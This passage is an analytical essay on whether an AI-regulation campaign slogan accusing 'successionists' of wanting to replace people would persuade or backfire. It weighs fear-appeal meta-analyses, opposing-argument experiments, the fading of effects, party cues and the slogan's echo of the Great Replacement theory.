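A typical conspiracy theory says that powerful people are secretly planning to harm everyone else. The successionist message also involves powerful people and harm, but it doesn't have to allege secrecy, because successionists such as Richard Sutton have argued their case in public. A campaign that names successionists and cites their public statements should sound less like a conspiracy theory than one claiming to expose Big Tech's hidden plan. This is a hypothesis, and the CAIS survey can't test it because its statement contained no accusation.

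Researchers could test it by asking people about regulation first, then whether the message sounded like a conspiracy theory. Even if many said yes, that alone would not be backlash. In the Engagious dial tests, for example, executives' warnings failed to persuade conservatives, but that isn't evidence that the warnings backfired.

### Fear and the belief that something can be done

A listener who believes the message may still give up. The usual theory of why is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises. A frightening message can lead people to control the danger, by doing what the message recommends, or to control their fear, by resisting the message. Which they do should depend on two beliefs:

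- **Self-efficacy:** I am able to do what the message recommends.
- **Response efficacy:** doing it will reduce the danger.

A smoker told to quit needs to believe that she can quit and that quitting will protect her lungs. A voter told to call his representative about AI can easily make the call, but he may doubt that it will change anything. Regulation requires many other people to act, so campaigners will probably find it harder to convince voters that calling works (response efficacy) than that they can do it (self-efficacy).

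Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who saw more frightening messages with people who saw less frightening ones or none, and measured the differences in attitudes, intentions and behaviour in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
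|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

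Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also said that people could do something useful. They still worked without that reassurance, which contradicts the strong version of the theory, that frightening messages backfire without it. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not clearly help or hurt.

This gives campaigners a reason to follow "They want to replace you" with a specific law and an explanation of how it would stop them, and to ask for a signature before asking for months of activism. But the comparisons between kinds of message are correlational, and messages that mention efficacy may differ from the others in other ways. Most of the samples also concerned health, where people can often protect themselves without legislation.

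### Whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. They mean that no kind of message, recommendation or audience had a reliably negative average effect. This doesn't rule out backfire from a particular message, because the effects varied far more than chance would explain. The confidence interval for the average implies a standard error of about 0.033, and 85% of the variation between samples was real, so we can roughly estimate how far the true effects were spread:

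standard deviation of true effects ≈ 0.033 × √248 × √0.85 ≈ 0.48

If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29 with that spread, about a quarter of them are below zero. Some of the spread must come from differences in study methods, so the real share may be lower. Still, a campaigner can't assume that a particular frightening message is harmless just because the average one is.

The apparent backfire in a study by Self and Rogers could be chance. A message that offered little efficacy had an effect of −0.55, and a version that offered more had an effect of +0.64, but each result came from only 42 people, and the margin of error on the first is about ±0.6. Wong and Cappella tested each version on about 277 people. Their low-efficacy message apparently had no effect (−0.01), while the high-efficacy one had an effect of +0.81.

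A few studies have measured backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one by Nyhan and others in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Null results are easier to find. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found no difference in who got a tetanus vaccine.

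Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who say these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach observed in 1953 that anxious listeners may ignore the message, forget it, or turn on the person frightening them, which would be especially bad for campaigners. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of the meta-analysis, also advises against relying on fear alone. She expects that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

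In a March 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or none. Republicans had more trust than Democrats, perhaps because their party held the White House. If so, resignation may be more of a problem among Democrats, even though they are usually more comfortable with regulation.

The accusation could reduce resignation by presenting the future of AI as a choice made by particular people, whom laws can stop. Or it could make resignation worse by describing those people as too rich and determined for any law to stop. Roniger's experiment didn't test either description, but its most frightening article had no clear advantage in winning support for a regulator, which suggests that campaigners shouldn't count on fear to build that support.

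### When opponents answer

Most message tests don't include opposing arguments. Dennis Chong and James Druckman included them in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which tested arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw arguments on one side and others saw arguments on both. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it, and strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. There were also signs that a weak argument could backfire when people saw it beside a strong opposing one.

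That last result should worry anyone who plans to use Larry Page's alleged remark. The remark might seem shocking on its own, but alongside a reply pointing out that it is Musk's memory of a private conversation, it may look like a weak argument and could make the rest of the campaign look weak too.

The job-loss experiment with a fictitious politician gives some idea of how opposing arguments about AI combine. The separate effects of its pessimistic and optimistic statements on demand for political intervention add up to 4.1 points, and the statement that combined both views had an effect of 4.0 points. The close match may be chance, but in this experiment good news about AI only partly offset the warning.

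A favourable message can also reduce support for rules when people see it alone. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's environmental impact made people more optimistic about it, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Companies therefore have a reason to respond to the claim that they want to replace people, and their response doesn't need to mention replacement.

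The argument that regulation harms innovation seems less damaging. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which people in both parties were receptive to that argument, but majorities in both still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. The result doesn't show how many people the argument persuaded. The survey followed a White House plan that opposed regulation as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. A rebuttal focused on China might be more effective than one about innovation in general.

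The reply that a quotation is out of context threatens the successionist message more than a generic warning, which may not quote anyone. To measure this extra weakness, researchers would show each message with and without the reply, then calculate:

extra loss = (support after the successionist message alone − support after the successionist message plus reply) − (support after the generic message alone − support after the generic message plus reply)

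If the reply cuts support by 5 points after the successionist message and 2 points after the generic one, the extra 3-point loss could wipe out the 2-point advantage in the earlier invented example. Detecting this difference would also require a large sample, because the estimate combines the noise from four groups.

### The fading of effects

The order of messages also affects which one people favor. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with the view they had formed.

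Suppose a campaign raises support by 6 points and half of the remaining effect disappears every two weeks:

remaining effect = 6 × (1/2)^(weeks ÷ 2)

After six weeks, 0.75 points of the campaign's gain remain. If an industry advertisement then lowers support by 3 points, support ends up 2.25 points below where it started. The industry's advertisement caused the fall and the campaign's message still helped slightly, but the result could be mistaken for backlash against the campaign. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison group that saw only the industry's advertisement.

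These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly the effect of a successionist message fades. People might remember an accusation against a named person more easily than a forecast. They might also remember the accusation more easily than the request to regulate.

### Party cues

People often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party. Ma and Miles (2025) tested this by telling people where the parties stood on a hypothetical American trade agreement. In both experiments, people supported the agreement less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. If Democrats adopted "They want to replace you" as a slogan, some Republicans might likewise turn against AI regulation because of who was asking for it, even if they agreed that nobody should replace them.

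Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI regulation. For now, there is not much of a party divide to build on.

| Poll | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% |

The Vanderbilt figures come from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* likewise reports that about two-thirds of 1,330 American citizens surveyed said the government had done too little about AI, with hardly any difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most respondents supported strong rules in its survey of almost 6,200 people, mostly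 in Republican-leaning states.

Agreement across parties in these polls may mean that voters have firm views about AI that a party leader couldn't easily change, or that leaders haven't yet told them what to think. *How new issues become polarized* favours the second explanation for politicians themselves. It attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to AI being a new issue without established party cues. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research suggesting that voters will fit AI into existing disputes about unions, companies and markets, and follow their leaders.

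Surveys give mixed results on whether there is a partisan divide. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, political ideology did not predict whether people thought AI required regulation. But *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany supported moderating AI for purposes such as safety and reducing bias more than other parties' voters did. The researchers think party leaders influenced these views, but people who care about bias may also be more likely to choose those parties. The two studies asked about different things, and "reducing bias" probably sounds more partisan than "regulation".

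American leaders are sending mixed signals about the AI industry. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, attacking the industry suits Democrats because it lets them accuse Republicans of giving Big Tech whatever it wants. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy said the AI industry "controls this White House". Yet all but one Republican senator had joined the Democrats to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and Republicans were openly split when the ban came up again. Republicans who dislike AI companies can therefore find leaders in their own party who agree with them.

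This gives campaigners a reasonable defence against partisan backlash. They can have Republicans deliver the message to Republicans, and avoid blaming a party for what companies do. It would be harder to keep others from using the message in a partisan way, especially during an election.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, asks people to think about AI's consequences through different identities, such as their economic one. It measures how they divide $100 between four organisations and whether they support policies on inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination. It could show whether identity changes people's priorities, but it doesn't measure support for limits on advanced AI.

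### "Replace you" and the Great Replacement

The word "replace" may carry a political association. The "Great Replacement", popularised by the French writer Renaud Camus, is a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. At the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, marchers chanted "You will not replace us."

"They want to replace you" has a similar structure, with a powerful "they", a deliberate plan and a threatened "you". But the replacements are machines, and the accusation doesn't target an ethnic group. The evidence also differs, because companies do sell software to do people's jobs and some successionists have published their views.

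The idea that listeners connect the message with the conspiracy theory is only a hypothesis. Similar wording doesn't prove that they do, and some may never have heard of the theory. A liberal who recognises the phrase might distrust the campaign, while someone who believes the theory might find the message familiar and like it. The association could therefore reduce support in one group, increase it in another, or have no effect on either.

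Campaigners could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read either "They want to replace you" or "They want machines to do everything you do", with the same text around it. Both groups would answer questions about regulation first and then say what the message brought to mind, so that the second task couldn't influence their answers to the first. If people mentioned immigration more often after reading "replace you", that would show the association. To show backlash, the test would also need a control group that read neither version.
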